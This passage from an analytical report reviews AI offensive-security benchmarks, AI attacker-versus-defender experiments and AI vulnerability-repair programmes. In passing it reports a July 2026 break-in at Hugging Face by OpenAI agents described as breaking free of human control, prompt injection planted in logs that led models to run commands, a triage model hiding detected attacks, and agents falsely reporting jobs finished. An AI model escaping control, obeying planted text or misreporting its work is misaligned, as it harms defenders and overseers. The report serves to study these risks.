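| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was strong on the first two groups of narrow tasks, but it failed nearly three-quarters of its attempts at the longer scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, this was partly because the model performed worse when a task required coherent reasoning over a long period or decisions under time pressure. It was also weak at orchestration (coordinating the parts of an operation) and operational security (keeping the operation from being exposed).

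GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the success rate on whole scenarios, while its scores on the first two groups could rise by only 6 and 15 points. Most of its advantage therefore appears when it has to join steps together. Some steps in the scenarios may also be harder than the Atomic Challenges, so better skill at individual steps could explain part of the gain.

Reliability now seems a larger problem than basic ability. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. It averaged 59% over all ten, so it must have succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at those nine. Failed attempts matter most to an attacker who gets only one try.

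Evasion barely changed between the two models. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, and because it succeeded every time in the other two groups, the two it never solved must both have been evasion challenges. With only 22 tasks across three groups, the 52% is a rough figure, and a one-point difference between models isn't meaningful. But the skill with no measurable improvement is also the one that AISI's ranges hardly test, so a model could make rapid progress on undefended ranges without getting any better at avoiding detection.

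### Attackers against AI defenders

Some ranges do have a defender. In *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran AI attackers against AI defenders on two professional training ranges, one modelled on a business network and the other on military infrastructure. They mainly tested whether AI agents could imitate known state-backed hacking groups well enough to mislead investigators, but the experiments also provide some of the little published evidence on how a complete attack fares against an active defender.

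Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all 20 experiments, which covered every combination of five groups it imitated, two defender models and the two ranges. One defender was also Opus 4.6, and the other was alias2-mini, a smaller model specialised in security.

Each defender had 30 minutes alone on the network to change passwords, tighten settings and restrict connections. The attacker then received an entry point and a set of objectives, and the two worked at the same time for about five and a half hours. The defender read alerts, login records and network traffic, and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services.

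The researchers counted an experiment as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the network's central account system or spread to three or more machines. They counted it as a successful defence if the attacker reached no machine, or only one from which it could not spread. On the business range, the attackers won all 10 experiments and took between 2 and 12 machines each time. On the military range, all 10 ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Both patterns held regardless of which model defended the network or which group the attacker imitated.

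The military network itself may explain much of the defenders' apparent success there. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over a business range completely and about 48 hours for a military one. If these were the same ranges, five and a half hours was long enough to take over the business range but far too short for the military one, even with no defender.

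Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. This is a fair reply, but a stalled attacker might still succeed with more time. The 48-hour figure shows that a patient attacker could eventually get through when there was no defender. Running the same attackers for the same time on the military range without a defender would show how much the defender contributed. The earlier work did include undefended comparisons, and adding a defender reduced attackers' success by 0 to 55%, depending on the experiment.

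The business results are more worrying because they came from a model that could not finish The Last Ones, and because the decisive events happened in the first two or three hours. An AI defender with a head start and access to the logs evidently does not guarantee a good outcome. But the defenders were also pre-summer 2026 models, and stronger ones might have done better.

The 20 experiments also used only two networks, with ten runs on each, and the networks differed in many ways besides their layout. They therefore provide little evidence about business or military networks in general. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the agent framework, and another works for the supplier of the ranges. The result does not obviously serve Alias Robotics' commercial interest, since the company's own defender lost every experiment on the business range.

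### Scoring what happened on the network

When defenders are present, a pass-or-fail score is not enough, because an attack that reaches its goal after setting off 400 alerts gets the same score as one that sets off none. Evaluators also need the logs from each machine and sensor.

The American defence contractor Booz Allen designed its Cyber Weapon Index to measure a model's ability to create and carry out cyber operations in a live environment. Scores are based only on activity recorded in network traffic, the logs of individual machines and central login servers, and intrusion-detection systems. The model's own claims are not counted, which is sensible because an agent's report that a job is finished is sometimes false.

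The index separates creation from execution. For creation, the model searches compiled programs for vulnerabilities without their source code. In the easy version it looks for planted flaws in a small part of the code, and in the difficult version it looks for zero-day vulnerabilities in a large part. This separation helps distinguish single tasks from whole attacks only if readers look at the separate scores, because a combined index could give the same number to a model that is excellent at finding flaws but cannot use them and to one that moves easily through a network using flaws that others have found.

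### The part of the gap that has closed

The best models can now combine the separate skills needed for an attack, which was still open to dispute in early 2026. In Zero Energy they chose their own route through an unfamiliar network, carried information across many hours of work, recovered from failures and reached the goal every time, at a cost that almost any criminal group could afford. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Astra was not involved, but the break-in suggests that models can also combine these skills outside a simulated network.

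It is much less clear how well models can carry out a whole attack against active defenders. The strongest models have been tested mainly where nobody responds to the attack, and the published contests with active defenders used an older model as the attacker. GPT-6 Astra's 52% on evasion suggests that good defenders would make attacks significantly harder, but only a test such as Zero Energy with a working SOC could measure how much harder.

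## From reported vulnerabilities to repaired software

A defender's work on a flaw is finished only when the repair is running on every machine that needs it. No benchmark tracks flaws to that point, but a competition, several companies' own programmes and a decade of public records each cover part of the process.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to August 2025 to test systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. Its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, also pitted autonomous systems against each other, but on specially written programs and without language models. Seven of the AI Cyber Challenge's 42 teams reached the final. Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues studied the finalists' code and the organisers' records in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*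 (2026). The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model use. They worked on C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that a model could not simply recall a published fix.

A patch earned up to six points and a PoC up to two, and both lost value as time passed. The organisers tested each patch against the PoCs of all seven teams, which is a stricter check than rerunning one known input. But a team that got half its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score on that challenge, whereas a real maintainer would have had to read and reject every wrong one.

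DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* breaks down the repairs of real flaws by programming language.

| Flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (63 in all) | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real, in C | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in Java | 12 | 11 |

A flaw counts as found or patched if any of the seven systems found or patched it, so the totals do not show what one system could do. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found, although DARPA's announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified. Some accounts give 77% found and 61% patched, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%.

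The 18 real flaws were in addition to the planted ones. Six cases are too few to show that C is harder to repair than Java, especially since the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

On average, teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes. DARPA's widely quoted cost of about $152 is for one successful submission of any kind, including a PoC or a verdict on someone else's bug report. Total spending was about $359,000, or roughly $6,600 for each flaw patched, counting 43 planted and 11 real ones. Seven teams did overlapping work, so a single efficient system might have cost much less.

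Four teams released their systems as open source on the day of the results, and DARPA promised that the other three would follow within weeks. It also added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into real software. FuzzingBrain, one of the finalists, had reported 62 flaws in real projects by February 2026, and maintainers had fixed 36 of them, according to Lbath and colleagues. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, now runs Patch the Planet, a programme that finds flaws in open-source projects and proposes repairs.

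### Rating agents on real software

Lbath and colleagues treat the competition as benchmark evidence because the organisers planted the flaws. In their review, which covers work up to November 2026, they base their main conclusions on software in real use. They give separate ratings for discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it, and checking the patch.

On the autonomy scale, a system at A0 contributes nothing. At A1 it advises a person, and at A2 it carries out steps that a person has specified. At A3 it runs a task with some human help, and at A4 it completes the task alone on a given target. At A5 it also chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods.

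A second scale grades how often the results are right. At C0 most are wrong, and at C1 most are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where no expert rate exists. C3 requires the same accuracy on code that specialists and fuzzers had already examined for years. The table shows when any system first completed each task on its own at C1 and C2, and the evidence behind the highest ratings.

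| Task | Alone, mostly right (A4, C1) | Alone, expert precision (A4, C2) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover a flaw | June 2025 | August 2025 | Independent confirmation |
| Validate a flaw | June 2025 | August 2025 | Independent confirmation |
| Patch a flaw | October 2025 | September 2026 | Reports with checkable details |
| Check a patch | October 2025 | September 2026 | Mostly developers' own reports |

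Agents had therefore reached A4 on every task before the restricted models of 2026 appeared. But working alone has a narrow meaning here. Having a person review the result afterwards does not lower the rating, since that review is how anyone learns whether the result was right. So a patching system can reach A4 even if its owners read every patch before releasing it.

The last column shows why Lbath and colleagues call repair the least measured part of their map. Independent security firms had assessed 1,752 vulnerability findings from Claude models and confirmed 90.6% of them, but no comparable assessment exists for patches.

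Language models did most of the reading for the review. Agents searched about 53,000 sources and scored the evidence, and two of the researchers then checked all 128 dated steps in the map. When the two first scored 16 entries themselves, they agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only 10. After they spelled out their rules and the agents rescored everything, they agreed on the highest level in 15 of 16. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because by then the researchers were reviewing answers the agents had already given. For patching, readers can directly consult the programmes that supply most of the evidence.

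### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that repairs flaws using a debugger, a code search tool and several kinds of automated testing. A second model compares the old and new code to find unwanted changes. In one case, a crash pointed to a memory overflow, but CodeMender traced the mistake to a different part of the program, which was losing track of nested elements in a document.

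Popa and Flynn (2025), who both work for Google, report in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes from the system in six months. They state that human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, but not how many patches the reviewers held back or the maintainers refused. The 72 fixes show that CodeMender can write repairs good enough for real projects, but its success rate can't be calculated without those numbers.

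In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to its OSS-Fuzz service. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, CodeMender tries to write a repair, which the maintainers receive with the bug report. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain that many maintainers have received large numbers of AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Google therefore sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and its engineers review each patch during the trial period. Kilian and Ingram describe this review as temporary, but nine months after first announcing CodeMender, Google was still not willing to send patches without it. Google has also made CodeMender more widely available to businesses through its cloud service, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

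### OpenAI's Defense Factory

The Defense Factory is OpenAI's system for finding and repairing flaws in its own software. It grew out of an internal emergency effort involving more than 250 people, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*. Agents list the company's systems, look for flaws, try to reproduce them in an isolated copy, find the team responsible and write a patch. People review the most important changes, and OpenAI says it expanded the agents' capabilities separately from their permission to make changes.

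OpenAI reports that engineers rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. This is the best published figure for AI-written repairs in working use, but it is self-reported, and OpenAI gives neither the number of fixes nor the period covered. A low rollback rate also doesn't establish that the fixes are complete, because engineers undo a fix when somebody notices that it causes trouble. A patch that blocks one route to a flaw but leaves another open causes no trouble until an attacker finds the second route. Some of the patches that stop a PoC but fail the developer's test would probably avoid rollback for the same reason.

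The review's rating of expert precision for patching depends on this figure. Lbath and colleagues describe the Defense Factory as a pipeline for partners and grade the evidence as checkable, but OpenAI's account covers its own systems and doesn't identify any of the repaired flaws. The lower grade for a developer's own claim seems fairer. Without the Defense Factory, the review would still support the claim that agents write real patches unaided and that most of these patches work, but it would not establish expert precision.

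### The arithmetic of a chain

OpenAI also gives rates for other stages of the process. Its agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. After that test, 0.81% were false positives. Teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments that named them as responsible. Multiplying such figures into one success rate for the whole system is sometimes legitimate.

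Suppose a flaw has to pass five stages: discovery, validation, patching, checking the patch, and installation. The chance of passing all five is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second given that it passed the first, and so on. If each of these conditional rates is 90%, the overall chance is 0.9^5, or about 59%, the same as in the earlier example of independent stages. Of 1,000 flaws, 900 pass the first stage, then 810, 729, 656 and finally 590. Repairing 900 of the 1,000 would require a rate of about 98% at each stage.

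Success rates from separate tests of each stage don't determine how many flaws the full chain will repair. Five teams could each test one stage on the same 1,000 flaws, always with correct input, and each report 90% success. The full chain would repair 900 flaws if every stage failed on the same 100, but only 500 if each stage failed on a different 100.

The AI Cyber Challenge figures can be multiplied because they cover the same set of flaws. The systems found 54 of 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 of those 54 (80%), which gives the 68% in DARPA's results. The same calculation means very little for OpenAI's figures. Multiplying the 63% of findings that were not duplicates by 19.5%, 90.6% and 99.47% gives about 11%, but OpenAI does not explain which findings each percentage covers. A finding that agents could not reproduce may also have been either a false alarm that they rightly dropped or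 a real flaw in a service that they could not get running.

Success rates from different programmes cannot be multiplied to give a meaningful end-to-end rate, because the programmes measure different flaws in different software and define success differently. For example, outside firms confirmed 94.2% of Anthropic's findings, 60.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's patches passed the developer's test, and 99.47% of OpenAI's fixes stayed in place. Multiplying these rates gives 57%, which does not describe any existing system. Calculating a useful end-to-end rate would require following one batch of flaws from discovery to installation of the fixes and recording where any dropped out.

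### More records, but no slower fixes

If AI systems are finding and repairing flaws at scale, public records should eventually show it. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and the share still rose when they compared only the same issuers and the same types of flaw.

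It is much harder to show how much of the increase is due to AI. Only 2,290 of the records from 2026, about 2.6%, name an AI system as the finder. The true share must be higher, since most records name no tool, but nobody knows by how much. The timing is consistent with AI contributing to the increase. Records that software vendors issue for their own products also grew fastest, which is consistent too, because vendors can run new tools on all their code. But six issuers account for two-thirds of the increase, so a change in how readily one of them publishes records could move the total.

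Some of the increase in CVE records represents repairs rather than unrepaired flaws, because vendors often publish a record when they release the fix.

Repair times have barely changed. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For flaws that outsiders reported in Chrome, the median fell slightly, from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 36–45 days in 2026. Chrome fixed flaws faster when the report named an AI system, in a median of 16–26 days.

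This stability is real, but it is weaker evidence about AI-found flaws than it appears. None of the 1,417 advisories credits an AI system. The programme gives vendors 120 days before it may publish, which pulls the median towards that deadline whatever the workload. The sample also includes only flaws that vendors fixed. Suppose a company receives 300 reports a quarter and fixes the 100 most urgent in about 100 days. Its median stays at about 100 days, while its backlog grows by 200 reports that the median excludes. In the most recent quarter the median was 148 days, the highest in the series. That could be the first sign of strain, but the figure covers only six weeks and 28 cases.

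### Reports that nobody has fixed

Anthropic has used its models to search open-source software for flaws since November 2025, and it tracks the results on a public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) reports that the models had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed group includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will probably choose not to fix, so the percentage measures how many of the reviewed candidates are real bugs, not how many are new or important.

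Maintainers had received 5,087 reports. The firms had checked 1,862 of them, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, without an outside check, so they may include false positives. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and fixed 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported. Reporting is a bottleneck as well as repair. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its reporting, and nobody has had time to report many of the confirmed bugs.

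Lbath and colleagues compared these results with those of other programmes. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel, use fuzzing and predate AI-driven discovery. Project Zero is a team of human experts at Google, and Big Sleep is Google's AI agent. The review and the dashboard differ by nine in how they split Anthropic's reports.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
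| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

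The syzbot row shows that maintainers left most bulk reports unfixed for months even before language models were involved. This is a reason for caution about concluding that AI systems now find flaws faster than people can fix them. The main change is that more organisations can now send thousands of reports.

Another possible explanation is that many of Anthropic's reports are too recent to have been fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for 22 May 2026, when the company had sent 1,596 reports and knew of 97 fixes. If all 629 fixes known by November belonged to those early reports, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them after more than five months. The real share is probably lower because some fixes must belong to later reports. Anthropic has since removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its totals, which could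 raise the 39% limit somewhat. Recency explains part of the low fix rate, but even the older reports fall well short of the 71% that OSS-Fuzz reached in 90 days.

Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known fix grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Not every fix was a response to a report. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed several entries in Anthropic's ledger where the patch seemed to predate the report, perhaps because someone else had found the flaw first.

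The difference between 25% and 5% in the two Anthropic rows may partly reflect outside review, since a maintainer has more reason to trust a report that an expert has reproduced. But the firms give priority to critical and high-severity flaws, which maintainers would fix sooner in any case, and the direct reports may be newer or include more mistakes, so the rows don't isolate the effect of review. Comparisons between programmes have the same problem on a larger scale, because Big Sleep's 87 reports and Anthropic's 5,087 differ in severity, in the projects that received them and in how long those projects have had to respond. Anthropic could measure the effect of review by choosing at random which of a set of similar findings go to a firm first.

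Judging by Patch the Planet's figures, sending a fix with a vulnerability report seems to help. In late October 2026 Trail of Bits listed 2,036 reports, of which 466 had a merged fix, 213 had a fix waiting for the maintainers, and 1,357 were "reported + confirmed". The three groups add up to the total, so the last one appears to contain the reports with no fix yet. Maintainers had merged the fix for 69% of the reports that had one. Most of the reports without a merged fix were waiting for someone to write one or decide whether one was needed. The programme may have fixed the clearest flaws first, so maintainers might not merge fixes for the remaining reports as often.

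### Fixed in the source code, still open in use

All of these programmes count a flaw as fixed when the project's developers have repaired their own code. Anthropic notes that this does not guarantee that many users have installed the repair. OpenAI's follow-up checks found a similar gap within the company, between the patches its engineers had merged and the fixes running on its machines. OpenAI then expanded its checks of deployed fixes, but left automatic reopening of unfinished cases switched off while it worked out how to allow for deployment delays.

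Most organisations are much further behind. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. The reasons for slow deployment are disputed, but discovery was clearly no longer the obstacle for these flaws.

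## Whether the missing part is the model or the system around it

OpenAI's Defense Factory depends on much more than a model, and people who build or study such systems disagree about what limits these systems. Some think it is the software around the model, some think it is the model itself, and others think it is the people who have to review, maintain and install the results.

### Eight conditions for a platform

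To turn a capable model into a platform, its builders have to cover all of an organisation's systems, give the model memory across weeks, and know its error rates at real volumes. They also have to limit what it may do, recover from its mistakes, protect it from hostile text in the data it reads, keep a record that people can review, and keep the cost bearable. The public evidence on these requirements is very uneven, and much of it comes from one simulation.

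Coverage matters because an attack usually leaves traces in several systems. Canale's simulated company keeps 35 kinds of log. One detection pipeline's recall fell from 72% to 28% without the logs of what programs do while they run. Canale also tried the pipelines on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a single kind of log. The pipelines found the staged attackers' activity only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

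The tests described so far lasted hours or days, so they show little about memory across weeks. Storage is probably not the obstacle. Canale's map of linked people, devices and accounts grew to 671,000 entries over 30 simulated days, and searching an entry's connections still took about 150 microseconds. Deciding what to forget is harder. When Canale let suspicion fade with a half-life of 24 hours instead of one hour, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) also warn in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that attackers could corrupt an agent's long-term memory.

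The most detailed error rates come from Canale's complete pipeline, in which ordinary software combines weak signals into alerts and Gemini 4 reviews some of them. Analysts saw 61% of the attacks and 5.8 false alarms a day. For types of attack that Canale had not used to tune the detection rules, the pipeline detected only 17%. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (Saju and Azim, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 12% for a system tested on real logs. At that rate, 20,000 harmless events would produce 2,400 false alarms. Critical events made up 40% of the paper's data, far more than most SOCs would see.

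Canale's simulation is good evidence for limiting what a model may do. When the model could close any alert, it hid 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. In the complete pipeline, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only when it reports high confidence. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25. It then hid 4 of 23 in three new simulations, so the rules reduced the damage from its mistakes but did not eliminate it.

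There is much less evidence on recovery. Canale simulated a system that automatically contained suspected attacks, and 2 of the system's 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. The study does not measure how long someone would take to notice and reverse those actions. OpenAI's rollback rate covers only the mistakes that engineers noticed.

Hostile text is a particular problem in security because attackers write some of the data that defenders' models read. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted misleading text in logs and tested GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, under 48 combinations of text, task and defence. The text succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest one. Two of the four kinds of text hardly ever worked, but the other two still succeeded 23.5% of the time against the strongest defence. That figure is more relevant when attackers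 can choose which kind to use.

The danger is greater when an agent can act on what it reads. *LogJack* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, another older model, executed planted commands in 86.2% of trials. Limits outside the model seem to help here too. In a very small test of Canale's complete pipeline, an attacker who could revise the text after seeing each verdict failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted.

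A record is useful only if a reviewer can check it. In Canale's tests, every event the models cited was in the evidence, but for real attacks only 56 to 68% of the cited events were part of the attack. Lazer and colleagues describe fully autonomous agents as hard to audit.

The computing cost looks manageable. Gemini 4 cost Canale about $1 a day for roughly 80 alerts, and the detection software cost less than $0.0003 per million events. Analysts' time is scarcer. When the simulated company's people and traffic grew tenfold, one pipeline's recall at a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%.

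### The case for the system

AISLE, a company that finds and repairs software flaws, argues that the system matters most. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISLE founder Fort tested whether small, cheap models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight models the function containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, with some context. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

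A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the *repaired* FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version. The models flagged the vulnerable version every time, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18 runs. Three models reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their answers were no help in telling whether the flaw was present. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

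Fort reasonably takes the false alarms as further evidence that the system around the model matters, since something has to filter them out. But this also changes what the first test shows, because recognising a flaw in a chosen function is, as Fort acknowledges, a small part of finding it among thousands of others.

To answer that objection, AISLE built a simple scanner that runs cheap models over a whole codebase. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that it found real bugs in both operating systems without hand-picked code. AISLE's *nano-analyzer* page warns that the tool will produce false positives. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both at first appeared to miss the showcased flaw, but a rerun made that result less clear.

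AISLE's work on live software is stronger evidence. Its system found all 12 of the new flaws that the encryption library OpenSSL announced in January 2026. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, the security expert Schneier endorsed this result as an example of AI security research that works. AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three CVEs in one FreeBSD release cycle, according to Fort in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. These results show that a company can do excellent work without exclusive access to a restricted model, but not that cheap models are enough, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and had its own experts. AISLE also sells the kind of system it recommends.

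Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), who work at NIST and in Grenoble, provide independent support in *Reinforcement Building*. They gave a language model the records of the tested model's repair attempts and had it propose changes to that model's harness. They kept a change only if it improved results on separate tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the changes for the first three models in the table, and Muse-Glimmer-30B proposed changes to its own harness.

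| Model | SEC-bench, basic → built harness | PatchBench, basic → built harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8% → 40.8% | 0.0% → 10.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% → 77.7% | 5.3% → 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5% → 91.8% | 16.0% → 28.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 87.5% → 87.5% | Not given |

The gains came from correcting each model's recurring failures. Gemma-4-31B often repeated the same command until it ran out of steps, so its new harness interrupts repetition, and unfinished attempts fell from 45% to 0.5%. Gemma-4-E4B tended to stop too early, so its harness prevents it from finishing until the PoC no longer causes a crash. A harness built for one model could make another perform worse, as when the one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 12.2 points.

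A harness that makes the model retest its patch against the PoC is especially helpful on SEC-bench, which accepts a patch once that PoC stops working. On the stricter PatchBench, even the best combination repaired fewer than a third of the flaws. Muse-Glimmer-30B may not have improved because a strong model needs less help, but a stronger model might have found useful changes to the harness. Gemma-4-31B gained only 6.5 points when it worked on its own harness. The calls to Opus 5.5 for Gemma-4-31B's harness cost only about $22, so a security team could plausibly rebuild a harness for each new model.

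### The case for the model

If better models no longer have these bad habits, much of the system around the model may become unnecessary. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) compared general coding agents with specialised attack systems on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. The paper ran Codex without any security features and took the specialised systems' scores from earlier papers.

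| Model | Plain Codex, average of two runs | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | None with this model |

The specialised systems led by 9.6 and 5.2 points with the same or nearly the same model, while moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points to plain Codex's score. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit, $5 a task compared with $0.75, but it solved 89 of the 104 tasks (86%) within the lower limit. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 also beat the 91% that PentestGPT V2 had reached with Claude Opus 4.5.

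The leads are uncertain. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the specialised systems, and they had to repair about 40 of the targets. When they ran Codex with GPT-5 twice under identical conditions, 22 tasks were solved in one run but not the other, so a lead of five to ten tasks could be partly chance. MAPTA, one of the specialised systems, did have a cost advantage that matters for a platform, at $0.206 a task compared with $0.266 for plain Codex.

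Codex is also a good harness. Two other general coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, averaged 53% and 50% with the same GPT-5 model, so the choice between plain harnesses mattered more than adding specialised components. Two sets of security instructions lowered Codex's score, whereas in *Reinforcement Building*, Gemma-4-E4B lost nearly all its gain when its original instructions were restored. Instructions seem to help when they address observed failures, as AIDA's may have done in alert triage, while general security advice may only hinder the model.

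The programmer antirez gives another reason to expect the model to be the limit. He argues that repeated runs of a weak model eventually stop producing new ideas, and that only a more intelligent model can then find the remaining flaws. The Linux kernel tests in *Patch-to-PoC* fit this argument, since no rerun succeeded on 36 of the 100 flaws. Fort's OpenBSD test is a partial counterexample because GPT-OSS-120b, a fairly small model, explained the flaw in one attempt. But it was given the relevant function, and most of the other models failed.

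The strongest evidence for this view comes from tasks with a clear automatic check. It is much weaker evidence that a better model would meet the other conditions for a platform. However capable the model is, an organisation needs software to record the model's actions and enforce its permissions, because a limit that relies on the model to follow it can fail when the model makes a mistake or follows misleading text.

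### The case for people and institutions

The third view is that better models and harnesses mostly add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be checked and fixed. In support of this, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, and organisations were slow to install fixes that already existed. Akamai, an online security company, calls human validation the main bottleneck and says that engineers downgrade most AI findings once they consider the business context. Its proposed remedy includes a service it sells, which blocks attacks at the edge of the network until a repair is ready.

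Bad reports take maintainers as much attention as good ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bug bounty because they received so much AI-generated spam, while AISLE was sending them five genuine CVEs, according to the company's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. More accurate systems would reduce this burden, so the human bottleneck is partly a technical problem. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelOne, another security vendor, describes security work as continuous, collaborative and often interrupted, unlike the narrow tasks in most benchmarks.

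Models could take over more of the review and repair, but they could not by themselves create a maintenance window for a hospital's scanners or decide who is responsible when an update breaks one. This third limit mainly affects defenders, because attackers don't need a maintainer's approval. Progress in models and harnesses may therefore help attackers sooner, even if it eventually helps defenders as much.

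### Problems that allow retries

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, distinguishes problems an agent can solve offline from those where it has to search for a solution in the real environment. Offline, the agent can search on its own copy of the software, check each attempt automatically, and use only the one that works. In the real environment, a wrong action may end the search permanently.

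Exploit writing is the clearest example of an offline problem. Heelan gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and six scenarios with different protections and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and its successful run on the hardest took just over three hours and cost about $50. QuickJS is far simpler than V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, but Heelan expected models to go on to harder targets, and later results on V8 show that they have.

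A larger budget gives an agent more chances to succeed at an offline task, but when the agent is moving through someone else's network, each further action also adds risk, because defenders may notice a mistake and remove it. If each action had an independent 0.1% chance of getting the agent removed, it would survive 1,000 actions 37% of the time and 5,000 actions less than 1% of the time.

The Zero Energy results do not settle the question about wrong actions, because there was no security team to remove the models and they could retry as freely as if they were working offline. The contests against AI defenders are a better test. The attackers won all ten contests on the business range, which suggests that a wrong action ends an attack only if the defenders notice it and respond well.

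The same distinction applies to defence. An agent can write and test a patch on a copy of the software, but installing it may interrupt a live service. In live contests between agents, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no significant advantage for attackers or defenders once defenders had to keep their services working as well as patch them.

Heelan proposed watching for companies that successfully sell agents to run production networks, where a wrong command can delete a database. Such sales would be an early sign that the same models can probably handle intrusions too. *LogJack* describes companies deploying agents for cloud operations, often with permission to execute commands. These deployments are a partial sign at most, since they don't show that the agents work reliably without people.

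### How to tell the views apart

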